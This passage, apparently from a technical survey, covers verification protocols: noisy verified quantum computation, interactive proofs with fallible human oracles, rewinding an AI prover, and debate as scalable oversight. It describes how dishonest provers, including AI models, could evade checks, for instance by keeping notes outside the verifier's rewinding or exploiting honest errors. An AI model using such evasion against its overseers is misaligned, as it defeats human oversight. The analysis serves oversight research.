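Anne Broadbent published a protocol for perfect hardware in 2018, and Broadbent and Nevin have extended it to noisy provers. The verifier needs only a device that prepares single qubits in a few standard states and sends them. It has a yes-or-no question and a quantum circuit that answers it wrongly with probability at most q, even on perfect hardware. This inherent error probability is conventionally 1/3, but any fixed value below 1/2 works.

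The protocol has N rounds. In each round, the verifier chooses a computation, an X-test or a Z-test with equal probability. It encrypts the qubits with random flips, so that each looks completely random to the prover. The prover applies the same list of gates in every round. Some gates need an extra qubit from the verifier, and the hidden states of these qubits determine whether the gates carry out the circuit or have no net effect. In a test they have no net effect, so the verifier knows what the results should be. In an X-test, every qubit starts at 0 and the verifier checks the final output. In a Z-test, every qubit starts in an equal combination of 0 and 1, and the verifier checks only some of the measurements made along the way.

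After the last round, the verifier calculates what share of each type of test failed. If either share reaches a threshold w, the verifier aborts. Otherwise, it accepts the majority answer from the computation rounds.

Broadbent's original protocol had a single round with one verdict. For q = 1/3, an honest prover with a true claim passes with probability at least 8/9, and a false claim passes with probability at most 7/9. The verifier could repeat this round and set a threshold for the overall pass rate, but that would tolerate less noise than counting failed tests separately from answers. If noise spoils a share p of the rounds and every spoiled round fails, the honest pass rate can fall to (1 − p) · 8/9, which reaches 7/9 at p = 1/8. Counting separately can raise this limit on p to 1/4.

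### Where the limit comes from

Suppose a dishonest prover corrupts a fraction m of the rounds. The corrupted computation rounds all give the wrong answer, and the others do so with probability q. The majority can therefore be wrong once

m + q(1 − m) ≥ 1/2, or m ≥ (1 − 2q)/(2 − 2q).

The prover can't tell the rounds apart, so corrupting this share of the computations means corrupting about the same share of the tests. A threshold slightly below this value will catch it. An honest prover passes if its noise makes it fail tests less often than the threshold allows. If p is the probability that an honest prover fails a single test round, Broadbent and Nevin's protocol can tolerate

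p < (1 − O(1/√N)) · (2q − 1)/(2q − 2).

The last fraction equals the one above, with the signs of the numerator and denominator reversed. The O(1/√N) term is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. With many rounds, the tolerable failure rate approaches 1/2 for q = 0 and 1/4 for q = 1/3. When q = 1/3 and the prover corrupts a quarter of the rounds, the remaining three quarters give right answers two thirds of the time, so half of all answers are right and half are wrong.

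The margin shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. For q = 1/3 and a one-in-a-million limit on each kind of failure, the theorem's formulas apply only when there are at least about 950,000 rounds. At that number of rounds, the threshold is 22.5%, and the honest prover must fail fewer than 20.6% of its tests. Halving the remaining distance to 25% takes about four times as many rounds.

A dishonest prover might try to learn from earlier rounds, or link its attacks across rounds through quantum entanglement. Broadbent and Nevin rule out both attacks by analysing a related protocol that is at least as easy to cheat. In that protocol, the verifier sends half of an entangled pair and keeps the other half, instead of preparing a qubit and sending it. Measuring the kept half later has the same effect as preparing the qubit at the start. The verifier can therefore wait until every round is over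 before deciding which ones were tests, so nothing the prover sees can help it avoid the tests.

No protocol can tolerate arbitrary noise, because a dishonest prover can imitate any noisy machine. Kapourniotis, Leichtle and colleagues (2025), in *Plugging Leaks in Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation and Verification*, observe that a secure protocol must treat very strong noise like malice. A verifier can reduce q, and so move the limit towards 1/2, by running the circuit several times within each round, but longer rounds accumulate more noise.

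The limit applies to a whole test round, so it restricts how long the computation can be. If each operation fails independently with probability 0.1%, and any failure spoils the test, the failure rate reaches 25% after about 290 operations. In much longer computations, the prover has to correct errors as it goes.

The method also needs an answer that the verifier can put to a vote. Wiesner and Pappa (2026) prove in *Verified delegated quantum computation requires techniques beyond cut-and-choose* that hidden tests alone cannot be both efficient and secure when the output is a quantum state. In their attack, the prover rotates one qubit by a tiny angle in every round. The angle can be small enough for the tests to miss it, yet the one state the verifier keeps is always slightly wrong. Under a strict definition of security, the chance of rejecting an honest prover plus the undetected error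 is at least 1/(4√N), where N is now the average number of tests. Even with a million tests, this sum is at least 0.025%. When the output is an ordinary answer, the majority vote makes the error shrink exponentially.

### The earlier protocol

Leichtle and colleagues use a different model of quantum computing, in which the prover links many qubits into a network and then measures them one at a time, at angles that determine the computation. The verifier sends each qubit with a secret rotation and adjusts its measurement angle to compensate, so the prover never learns the real angles.

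For the tests, the verifier colours the network so that no two linked qubits share a colour. In each test it picks one of the k colours at random. Qubits of that colour become traps, whose measurement results the verifier can predict, and the others become dummies that isolate the traps from each other. A harmful error may affect only one colour, in which case a test detects it with probability 1/k. A liar that has to corrupt a quarter of the rounds may therefore fail only a quarter of 1/k of the tests, so the threshold has to be lower:

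w < (1/k) · (2q − 1)/(2q − 2).

Here w is again a share of the tests. Any useful network needs at least two colours. With two colours (k = 2), the limits are 1/4 for q = 0 and 1/8 for q = 1/3. These are half the limits of Broadbent and Nevin, who describe their result as behaving like a version with k = 1. Some networks need more than two colours, and redesigning them to need only two can take many more qubits.

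That improvement requires every harmful error to show up in both types of test. Broadbent and Nevin's proof assumes this, but the Z-tests they describe do not check the final output, so an error that reverses only the output would pass every Z-test. The separate thresholds still stop a liar that uses only this error, because the X-tests fail often enough. But if another harmful error shows up only in Z-tests, a liar could use each error in half of the corrupted rounds, and each type of test would fail only half as often. The safe limit could fall to 1/8 for q = 1/3, the same as for Leichtle and colleagues. This is an inference from the description of the tests, not a published criticism, though Abdul Sater and Ollivier also liken Broadbent's two types of test to the case k = 2.

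In Abdul Sater and Ollivier's own circuit protocol, the threshold depends heavily on how much each test covers. The basic version checks one measurement per test, so k is one more than the number of T gates, the operations that make a circuit hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. With 99 T gates and q = 1/3, the threshold has to be below 0.25%. Abdul Sater and Ollivier also describe how to design tests that check several measurements at once.

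The protocol of Leichtle and colleagues also hides the computation, whereas Broadbent and Nevin's verifier tells the prover which circuit to run. In addition, it lets either side restart a round with fresh random choices if a device visibly fails. This helps an honest prover avoid many failed tests but doesn't help a dishonest one, because the prover can ask for a repeat only while the round is in progress, before it could learn whether the round was a test.

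Van Dam and colleagues derived a formula for the number of rounds this protocol needs. With their choice of k = 2 and q = 1/3, and a security level of one in a thousand, it gives about 17,000 rounds if an honest prover fails 5% of its tests. If the prover fails 10%, it gives about 177,000, because that rate is much closer to the limit of 12.5%. The best threshold is usually about a quarter of the way from the honest failure rate to the limit, or roughly 7% when the honest rate is 5%.

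In *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (2023), Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues report running such a protocol between a trapped-ion prover and a verifier that measured single photons at the other end of an optical fibre. Van Dam and colleagues judge that current networked hardware cannot yet meet the 12.5% limit. Their case study therefore uses a two-qubit computation with q = 0, for which the limit is 25%.

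### When the verifier's noise depends on its secrets

These protocols assume that the prover cannot recognise the tests, that the verifier knows the correct test results, and that the noise is somewhat regular from round to round.

Only completeness depends on how regular the noise is, because soundness already covers anything the prover's hardware might do. Broadbent and Nevin assume that an honest prover fails each test independently with the same probability. Leichtle and colleagues allow the noise to differ between rounds, as long as it has no memory and the failure probability always stays below the limit. A machine that drifts out of calibration for an hour might fail so many tests in a row that the verifier aborts, even if the machine's long-run failure rate is low.

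The verifier can detect errors because it knows the correct test results. *Unifying Quantum Verification and Error-Detection* (Kapourniotis, Kashefi and colleagues, 2022) shows that tests must detect deviations that could change the answer and should ignore the rest. For example, one of the two flips used in the encryption has no effect on a qubit about to be measured as 0 or 1. A test that failed because of such a flip would reduce completeness without improving soundness.

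The prover's noise cannot systematically depend on the type of round, because the prover receives the same instructions and random-looking qubits in every round. However, the verifier's equipment prepares each qubit according to the secret settings, so its noise can depend on them. If some settings are noisier than others, the prover may be able to tell tests from computations, and noise may affect the two differently. The test failure rate then no longer measures the errors in the computation, even though the verifier still knows the correct test results and the noise may still be independent from round to round.

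Noise in the verifier's equipment can damage soundness directly. Suppose the verifier's device prepares the test qubits well and the computation qubits badly, so that noise spoils 5% of the tests but forces a wrong answer in 40% of the computation rounds. With q = 1/3, the other 60% are right two thirds of the time, so only 40% of all the answers are right. The tests pass, and the verifier accepts the wrong answer from an honest prover. A dishonest prover could also use the differences in noise to recognise the tests.

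Acalapati and colleagues calculate how much of this the protocol can withstand if the prover is honest but noisy. Let ε be the average difference between the qubits as the device actually prepares them and as they would be if every setting had the same noise. In a computation with S qubits, the probability of any event in a round changes by at most Sε, so the threshold has to satisfy

w < (1/k) · (2q − 1)/(2q − 2) − (1 + 1/(k(1 − q))) · Sε.

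On the H1-1, researchers measured differences of around 0.01, although the usual measure of preparation error, an average over the settings, was below 0.001. With ε = 0.01 and k = 2, no threshold works for more than 7 qubits if q = 1/3, or for more than 16 if q = 0. Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues had run computations on networks of up to 52 qubits on the H1-1 by measuring and reusing its 20 physical qubits (*On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit*, 2024).

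One remedy is to calibrate the equipment so that every setting has similar noise. In simulations of a qubit based on a defect in diamond, Acalapati and colleagues reduced ε more than tenfold compared with a standard calibration method.

Another approach is to spread each secret over several qubits. In the 2025 protocol by Kapourniotis and colleagues, the verifier sends several qubits with separate random rotations, and the prover merges them into one whose rotation depends on them all. The prover learns the final rotation only if all the separate rotations leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, merging six reduces the risk to one in a trillion. In a run of 20,000 rounds with 50 qubits each, the chance that any of the million final rotations leaks is then at most one in a million. The proof assumes that each separate rotation leaks either completely or not at all, and Kapourniotis and colleagues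 leave open the case of a device that always leaks a little.

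## Computations that consult a fallible oracle

In the protocols for delegated and quantum computation, the verifier can do every check itself. It evaluates a polynomial at a random point, or it knows the result of a test it prepared. For a long legal contract, the verifier has no such check, so it has to consult an oracle, such as a human expert.

### Where the algebra stops

Shamir extended sum-check to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point, such as (7, 20) modulo 101. If the computation consults an oracle, the polynomial depends on the oracle's answers, so the verifier needs an answer at (7, 20), but the oracle only answers questions labelled with zeros and ones.

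Suppose the oracle's answers to questions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The simplest polynomial with these values is 1 − y + xy, which equals 20 at (7, 20) modulo 101. If the answer to (0, 1) were 1, the value would be 1. All four answers affect the result, so the verifier would have to ask all four questions. With labels of 40 binary digits, it would have to ask about a trillion questions.

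A result relativises if it stays true when every party gains access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts that he and Sipser built an oracle in 1986 for which some claims of the form "no solution exists" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that some such claims have none even without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow helped disprove that conjecture, using algebra that does not relativise. He also shows that IP = PSPACE still holds if the oracle gives values of its polynomial as well, which suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of those values.

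The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has a rule of thumb, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, as an oracle does, but their judgement can't be rewritten as a polynomial. Debate satisfies the rule because the competing provers can narrow their dispute to a question that the oracle can answer.

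### What a single prover cannot do

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that one prover is not enough for some computations in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For any t, some computation takes about t steps, but no verifier can check it by asking the oracle only a vanishing fraction of t questions. This holds even if the proof is long and interactive, the verifier does plenty of other work, and soundness is required only against provers with limited computing time.

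The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a computation that asks an oracle a million questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even. If the claim is true for one oracle, flipping one of its answers at random makes the claim false. A verifier that asks 1,000 questions finds the changed answer with probability at most 0.1%. A liar can run the honest prover's program with the old answer and send exactly what the honest prover would have sent before the change, so the verifier accepts almost as often as before. Limiting the liar's computing time does not help, because the lie takes no more work than an honest proof.

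A dishonest prover again needs only one false step. A general method for single provers must therefore assume something about the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues give protocols for one assumption of each kind.

### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues represent a computation as a circuit with ℓ oracle gates, each of which returns the oracle's answer to one yes-or-no question. The circuit is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output. A liar must therefore falsify more than εℓ answers to get a false output accepted.

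If later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change which questions are asked next. Suppose a review first asks whether a contract is a lease, and then asks either 99 questions about leases or 99 about sales. If the first answer is wrong, the other 99 may still be right for the questions asked, so the definition counts only one error in 100. If that error can reverse the verdict, the review is not even 1%-robust, however well it tolerates later mistakes. Li and colleagues measure a related kind of fragility in debates with a number called fractional block sensitivity.

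Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input. This excludes a simple majority vote, because a single answer can decide a vote of 501 to 499. A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), requires robustness only for the input in question, so a vote of 600 to 400 qualifies with ε just under 10%. The verifier may not know in advance how close a vote is, but it could ask the prover to show a wider margin. If the prover has to list at least 520 yes answers out of 1,000 and at most 500 are really yes, at least 20 of the listed answers must be false.

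Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right means little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. However, repeating every question equally often does not make a computation more robust in their sense. If one answer in 1,000 decides the result, a liar has to falsify 0.1% of the answers. If five people answer every question, the liar has to falsify three of 5,000 answers, or 0.06%.

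It would be better to put the crucial question to 21 people and the others to one person each. The liar would then have to falsify 11 answers out of 1,020, which is just over 1%. But each crucial question has to account for about 2% of all the answers, so this works for at most about 50 crucial questions. These calculations are not in the paper, which leaves a formal theory of redundancy as an open problem.

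### Spot checks without a fixed list

Robustness suggests a simple test in which the prover lists all its queries and their answers, and the verifier checks a few of them with the oracle. The verifier must also know that the computation makes these queries and that the answers lead to the claimed output, but it doesn't have time to read the whole list.

In an interactive proof of proximity, a prover helps a verifier test whether a long string has some property. The verifier can look up individual entries in the string. If the string has the property, an honest prover convinces the verifier. If more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the string to have the property, the verifier almost always rejects, whatever the prover does. Here the string is the true list of questions and answers, and the property is that it leads to the output "yes".

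The simplest protocol is for non-adaptive computations, whose oracle queries depend only on the input, not on earlier answers. The two parties run the proof of proximity until the verifier knows which entries to look up. The number of entries is proportional to 1/ε. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each query to the oracle and compares its answer with the prover's. The prover then uses the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol for layered circuits to show, without involving the oracle, that the computation does make these queries.

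The prover doesn't have to commit to a list, because the last two checks force it to send entries from the true one. If the claim is false, robustness means the true list is too far from any list that leads to "yes", so the proof of proximity fails.

This argument fails when the questions are adaptive. The second-level questions depend on the oracle's first-level answers, so the prover cannot justify them without the oracle. Another proof of proximity would show only that they follow from *some* list close to the true first-level answers. With 1,000 answers and a tolerance of 1%, there are more than 10²³ such lists, and different ones may lead to different questions. The prover could wait to see which entries the verifier queries and then choose a convenient list. Robustness does not prevent this, because it protects the final output and not the intermediate questions.

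To stop this, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum of each level's list at the start. If at most one answer in a list of zeros and ones may be wrong, the checksum can consist of two numbers, the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. Two different lists with at most one wrong answer each differ in at most two places. If their plain sums agree, one list must have a 1 and a 0 where the other has a 0 and a 1. Their weighted sums then differ by the distance between those places, so the lists cannot have the same checksum.

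A list far from the true one might have the same checksum, but the proof of proximity rejects such lists. Together, the two checks leave the prover only one possible list at each level. The verifier works backwards from the output, checking at each level that the sampled questions follow from earlier lists that match their checksums. At the first level, the questions depend only on the input. Tolerating ρ wrong answers takes a checksum of 2ρ numbers. For a million answers and ε = 1%, that is 20,000 numbers.

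### Fixing the list first

Cryptography allows a simpler protocol that also handles adaptive questions. The prover computes the whole list of questions and answers and sends a short fingerprint of it, the root of a hash tree, which later lets the prover reveal single entries but not change them. It then gives a short argument that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that running the computation with the listed answers produces exactly the listed questions and the output "yes". The verifier draws 2/ε random positions only after receiving this argument, and puts the questions at those positions to the oracle. It rejects if any of the listed answers is wrong.

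If more than a fraction ε of the list is wrong, the probability that the sample contains no wrong answers is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. As in any argument system, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing time.

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with rewinding. A verifier that controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state once the model has computed its list. The verifier then asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored model has no record of the earlier question, so its answers have to come from one fixed list. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. The method avoids cryptographic assumptions, which Guan and colleagues are reluctant to rely on because AI is increasing the scrutiny of such assumptions.

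In one experiment, the oracle is a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation takes a majority vote over many of these guesses. With up to 67 million votes, the verifier queried the oracle a median of about 76 times for a soundness error of about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long. So few queries are enough only if a dishonest prover would have to falsify roughly 30% of the votes to change the result. For a computation whose result could be changed by falsifying only 1% of the oracle's answers, the same soundness error would require about 2,760 queries.

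### One question to a polynomial

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the computation does not have to be robust. Suppose the oracle computes x² + 1 modulo 101, and the computation queries it at 3 and then 5. The prover commits to a polynomial for the queries, G(z) = 2z + 1, which equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It also commits to one for the answers, F(z) = (2z + 1)² + 1, which equals 10 and 26 at those points. It then argues that the computation produces the claimed output given these queries and answers.

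The verifier picks a random point, say z = 7. The prover reveals G(7) = 15 and F(7) = 24, and the verifier asks the oracle about 15 and also gets 24. A lying prover who wants the second answer to be 27 might commit to F(z) + z − 1, which equals 30 at z = 7 rather than 24, so the check fails. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so in a large enough field, one oracle question catches a single false answer among millions.

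Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But their protocol assumes that the oracle answers at every point of the field, and a human expert cannot do that here or in sum-check.

The four protocols of Chen and colleagues require very different amounts of work from the verifier. Logarithmic factors aside, the number of rounds in the non-adaptive protocol is proportional to the circuit's depth D, and the number of oracle questions is proportional to 1/ε. The verifier's running time is proportional to εℓD + 1/ε + n for an input of length n. With d levels of adaptive questions, all three quantities grow by a factor of d. The hash-based protocol still uses about 1/ε questions, but it removes the εℓD term from the running time and takes a constant number of rounds. The low-degree protocol uses one question, takes time proportional to n, and needs a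 logarithmic number of rounds. The last two protocols rely on cryptography, while the first two are sound against any prover.

With a million oracle gates, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, the εℓD term is a million, so the verifier asks the oracle fewer questions but saves little time. The verifier could treat the circuit as only 0.01%-robust, which would reduce this term to 10,000 but raise 1/ε from 100 to 10,000.

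### A robust computation and a fallible prover

An ε-robust computation gives the right output despite some wrong answers, but its prover may still fail the verifier's checks. All these protocols, including the rewinding version, assume that an honest prover passes every check. In the hash-based protocol, the verifier rejects if even one sampled answer differs from the oracle's.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the honest prover asks the oracle all ℓ questions, and only the verifier asks fewer. If the oracle is a human expert, an AI prover will have to predict most of the answers instead, and it is likely to get some wrong.

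Suppose the computation still gives the correct output when a fraction ε = 1% of the answers are wrong. The verifier needs 459 spot checks to catch a list with 1% wrong answers 99% of the time. An honest prover that gets 0.1% of its answers wrong passes all 459 checks only 63% of the time, even though its output is correct.

Suppose the verifier instead samples 2,000 answers and accepts up to 8 wrong ones. The honest prover has 2 wrong answers in the sample on average and passes 99.98% of the time. A liar has to falsify more than 1% of the list, so it has at least 20 wrong answers in the sample on average and passes at most 0.2% of the time. Both completeness and soundness improve, but the check takes about four times as many oracle questions.

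The protocol remains sound because the tolerated error rate, 0.4%, is below ε. If the verifier accepted up to 30 wrong answers, or 1.5%, a dishonest prover with just over 1% of its answers wrong would pass about 99% of the time. The tolerance must be above the honest error rate and below the computation's robustness, and the verifier needs more samples as those two get closer.

This relaxation is not in the paper, but it fits the soundness proof of the hash-based protocol. That proof first shows that the prover has committed to one list that leads to the claimed output. If the claim is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the list is wrong. The proof then uses the probability that a random sample contains no wrong answers. Replacing this with the probability that the sample contains at most 8 wrong answers leaves the rest of the proof unchanged, as long as the verifier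 still rejects any entry that does not match the fingerprint.

The honest prover can also complete the rest of the protocol with a slightly wrong list, as long as it used the same wrong answers to work out its later questions and its output. If it recorded one answer and calculated with another, the short argument fails. But ordinary software can do these calculations exactly, and the prover can check them before sending anything.

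The other protocols of Chen and colleagues are harder to relax. Without the fingerprint, the proof of proximity reads the same sampled entries, and its soundness proof requires them to match the true list exactly. In the low-degree protocol, one wrong answer changes the committed polynomial almost everywhere. If a prover with a 0.1% error rate had to give 1,000 answers, it would get them all right, and so pass, only 37% of the time. If the degree is low enough, though, the prover could first correct its answers with Lipton's method for the permanent.

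### Wrong oracles and different oracles

In these calculations, an answer is wrong if it differs from the oracle's. Any mistakes by the human expert use up part of the same allowance. Suppose the computation is 1%-robust and the expert is wrong on 0.4% of its questions. To guarantee a correct output, the verifier has to reject any list that differs from the expert's answers on more than 0.6% of questions. The test with 2,000 samples would accept a list just over that limit about 15% of the time, so the verifier would need a larger sample. In an adaptive computation, a liar might also use a few false early answers to steer later questions towards topics on which the expert is often wrong.

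The prover and the verifier may also consult different people. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a company that claims, for example, that 3% of its model's outputs are harmful. An auditor wants to check this without judging many outputs itself. Both sides estimate the rate from samples, so the auditor has to accept claims that are slightly off and reject those that are far off. Let g be the gap between the largest error the auditor must accept and the smallest it must reject. If the judges always agree, the company has to judge on the order of 1/g² outputs and the auditor only about 1/g.

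In the version for judges who sometimes disagree, the company states the total score for a sample and repeatedly splits it into smaller parts until a random choice leaves one output. The auditor judges that output and rejects with probability equal to the difference between its score and the company's. If the average difference between the judges is at most κ, the protocol works as long as g is greater than 2κ. The factor of 2 arises because disagreement makes an honest company fail some comparisons and can also hide part of a false claim.

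The auditor needs on the order of g/(g − 2κ)² judgements, where g is the gap and κ is the fraction of outputs on which the judges disagree. With a gap of 5 percentage points and no disagreement, this is 20 judgements, ignoring constant factors. It rises to about 56 if the judges disagree on 1% of outputs and to 500 at 2%, and the guarantee no longer holds at 2.5%.

Couteau and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which the prover and the verifier each see the input through random noise that stays the same when they look again. If the honest prover sees the input without noise and the noise rate is known, proofs of proximity exist for every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Otherwise, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some problems in a simpler class have no such proof.

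## Debate in which the debaters state probabilities

A single prover cannot convince a verifier that the number of yes answers among a million oracle answers is even, unless the verifier asks the oracle a large share of the questions itself. With two competing provers, the verifier needs to ask only one question. The provers repeatedly halve the list, as in the dispute over prime numbers. In each round, Alice states whether the count is even or odd in each half, and Bob picks a half where she is wrong. After 20 rounds, one answer remains, and the verifier checks it with the oracle.

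The same bisection game works for any step-by-step computation. Alice states the computer's full state halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue until the judge only has to carry out one step. Irving and colleagues summarise the power of debate as DEBATE = PSPACE. If both debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks one written solution can decide only problems in NP, and letting an opponent reply extends that range. A single prover can use sum-check to prove answers to all the problems in PSPACE, but bisection also works when the steps consult an oracle.

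### Two servers and a referee

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum apply this idea to rented computers in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same program to two servers. If their results differ, there must be a first step that both servers started in the same state and ended in different states. The client, acting as referee, finds that step by binary search over short fingerprints of the states, then runs the step itself. The client gets the right result if at least one server is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum tested a version for Windows programs on live cloud servers.

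*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Its referee narrows a dispute about training first to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The guarantee assumes that honest servers always get identical results. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, machine-learning hardware breaks this assumption because different processors round differently. Two honest servers could therefore enter a dispute, and the referee would find at least one of them guilty. Arun and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of every floating-point operation, which adds about 60% overhead to running or training a small Llama model on one type of GPU. Yao and colleagues leave the order free and tolerate small differences.

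### One slip is enough

An honest server can also make a mistake. Suppose a memory fault corrupts step 700,000 of a million, while a dishonest server computes everything correctly except the last step, which it falsifies. The servers first diverge at step 700,000, where the dishonest one is right. The referee therefore rules against the honest server and accepts the false result without checking the last step. The dishonest server doesn't need to know where the honest one made its mistake.

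Random spot checks often miss a single wrong step, but an opponent can direct the judge to it. If Alice is defending a true claim but gets one halfway state wrong, Bob can choose the half that ends in it, and she then has to defend a false claim. Bob's mistakes are just as damaging when her claim is false, as in the prime-counting example.

A debate over a million steps takes 20 rounds. If the honest debater has an independent 1% chance of erring in each round, and its opponent exploits every error, Alice wins 82% of debates about true claims and 18% of debates about false ones. Holding 69 debates and taking the majority verdict would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to below one in a million, whether the claim is true or false. Repeating the debate would not help if the dishonest debater found a question on which the honest one always makes the same mistake.

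### How few bits the judge must read

In the bisection game, the judge may have to read many long descriptions of the computer's state. In an alternative called cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob can point to one wrong step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use cross-examination to study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

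For a circuit with s gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which take one bit each. The total is at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

The judge's own calculation is also a circuit, so the debaters can argue about it and the judge need not carry it out. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this to show that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. It also proves that the judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions, so if the answer depends on every bit of the input, ℓ must be at least log₂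 n. A judge who chooses at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

These results assume that the judge reads every bit correctly. If the judge independently misreads each bit with probability 1%, the judge reads all 23 correctly 79% of the time. The errors mostly help a lying Alice. When Alice is honest, all her gates are right, so misreading Bob's pointer only sends the judge to another correct gate. She can lose only if the judge misreads one of the three gate values, which happens at most 3% of the time. When Alice has falsified a single gate, Bob also needs the judge to read the whole pointer correctly, so Alice can win up to 21% of the time.

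With a trillion gates, this rises to 35%. For the million-gate circuit, reading each bit three times and taking the majority reduces it from 21% to 0.7%, but only if the judge's errors are independent across readings. These figures follow from the protocol's rules and do not appear in the paper.

### A probability for every step

So far, each step has had one right answer, but questions of human judgement often don't. If three quarters of experts would say that a study is flawed, a debater could honestly answer either "flawed" or "sound", and the judge might consult an expert who disagrees. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their method of debating a simulation works only for deterministic processes.

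In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let Alice state a probability instead. In their protocol, the honest debater also needs only polynomial time, even if the opponent has unlimited time. Li and colleagues note that the protocol covers a more limited class of problems than the original form of debate. A human must in principle be able to check the whole argument step by step.

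One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review follows a written plan, which is to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws and combine the rest. Carrying out the plan is a computation M with T steps, some of which require human judgement. The paper models this judgement as an oracle whose answer to each question is random, with a fixed probability of yes. Alice claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3. If her claim is false, that probability is at most 1/3.

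At each step, Alice states the probability p̂ that the result is yes, given the results so far. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters choose the numbers, so neither can react to the other's choice. The outcome is the part of the two numbers' sum after the decimal point. As long as one debater chooses at random, the outcome is random, whatever the other chooses. The step counts as yes if the outcome is at most p̂. For example, if Alice says that people would call a study flawed with probability 0.75, and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the outcome is 0.33, so the step counts as yes and the review discards the study.

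Bob can then stop the debate or let it continue. If he never stops it, the judge accepts the result of the last step without checking anything. If he stops it, the judge collects many human answers to that one question and compares the share of yes answers with p̂. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the computation is to small changes in the oracle's probabilities.

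### When tiny deviations add up

Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.97%, the output is yes 74% of the time. If a debater understates each probability by only 0.1 percentage points, that figure falls to 27% and the verdict changes.

The protocol therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. If O is the true oracle and O′ is any other, then

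|P[M outputs yes with O] − P[M outputs yes with O′]| < K · (largest difference between the probabilities of O and O′ on any question).

In the example, K must be above 468. For any computation of T steps, K is at most of order T. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves work on long computations only if K grows more slowly than √T.

A majority vote can fall on either side of this line. If each of T answers is equally likely to be yes or no, K is about 0.8√T, and the judge could just as well ask all T questions. If each is yes with probability 60%, a liar would have to shift every probability by 10 percentage points to make the vote even, so K is at most 10 however large T is. Robustness in single-prover protocols also depends on the margin of a vote, but there a liar falsifies a few answers completely instead of shifting all of them slightly.

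### Where 3/5 and 2/5 come from

An honest debater estimates each probability by predicting many human answers to the question. Alice makes enough predictions that her estimate is within 1/(8d) of the true probability, except with probability at most 1/(50T). If Bob challenges her, the judge's sample estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. When both are this close, they differ by less than 1/(4d), so Alice passes.

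If nobody stops the debate, the debaters have in effect run M with a slightly different oracle, whose probabilities are all within 1/d of the true ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the probability of a yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. On a true claim, Alice therefore wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50) · (49/50) ≈ 0.634,

which is above the stated completeness of 3/5. One factor of 49/50 allows for an unlucky sample by the judge, and the other for errors in Alice's estimates over all T steps.

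When Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob makes his own estimate at each step and stops the debate if hers differs from it by 1/(2d) or more. This is twice the judge's tolerance, so he rarely challenges a number that the judge would approve. What happens depends on how far Alice's number is from the truth:

| Alice's error | What Bob does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/(8d) | Almost never stops the debate | The Lipschitz condition limits the damage |
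| From 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | May or may not stop it | If he does, he wins at least 98% of the time; otherwise the Lipschitz condition limits the damage |
| 3/(4d) or more | Almost always stops it | The judge almost always rules for him |

A lying Alice therefore wins with probability at most

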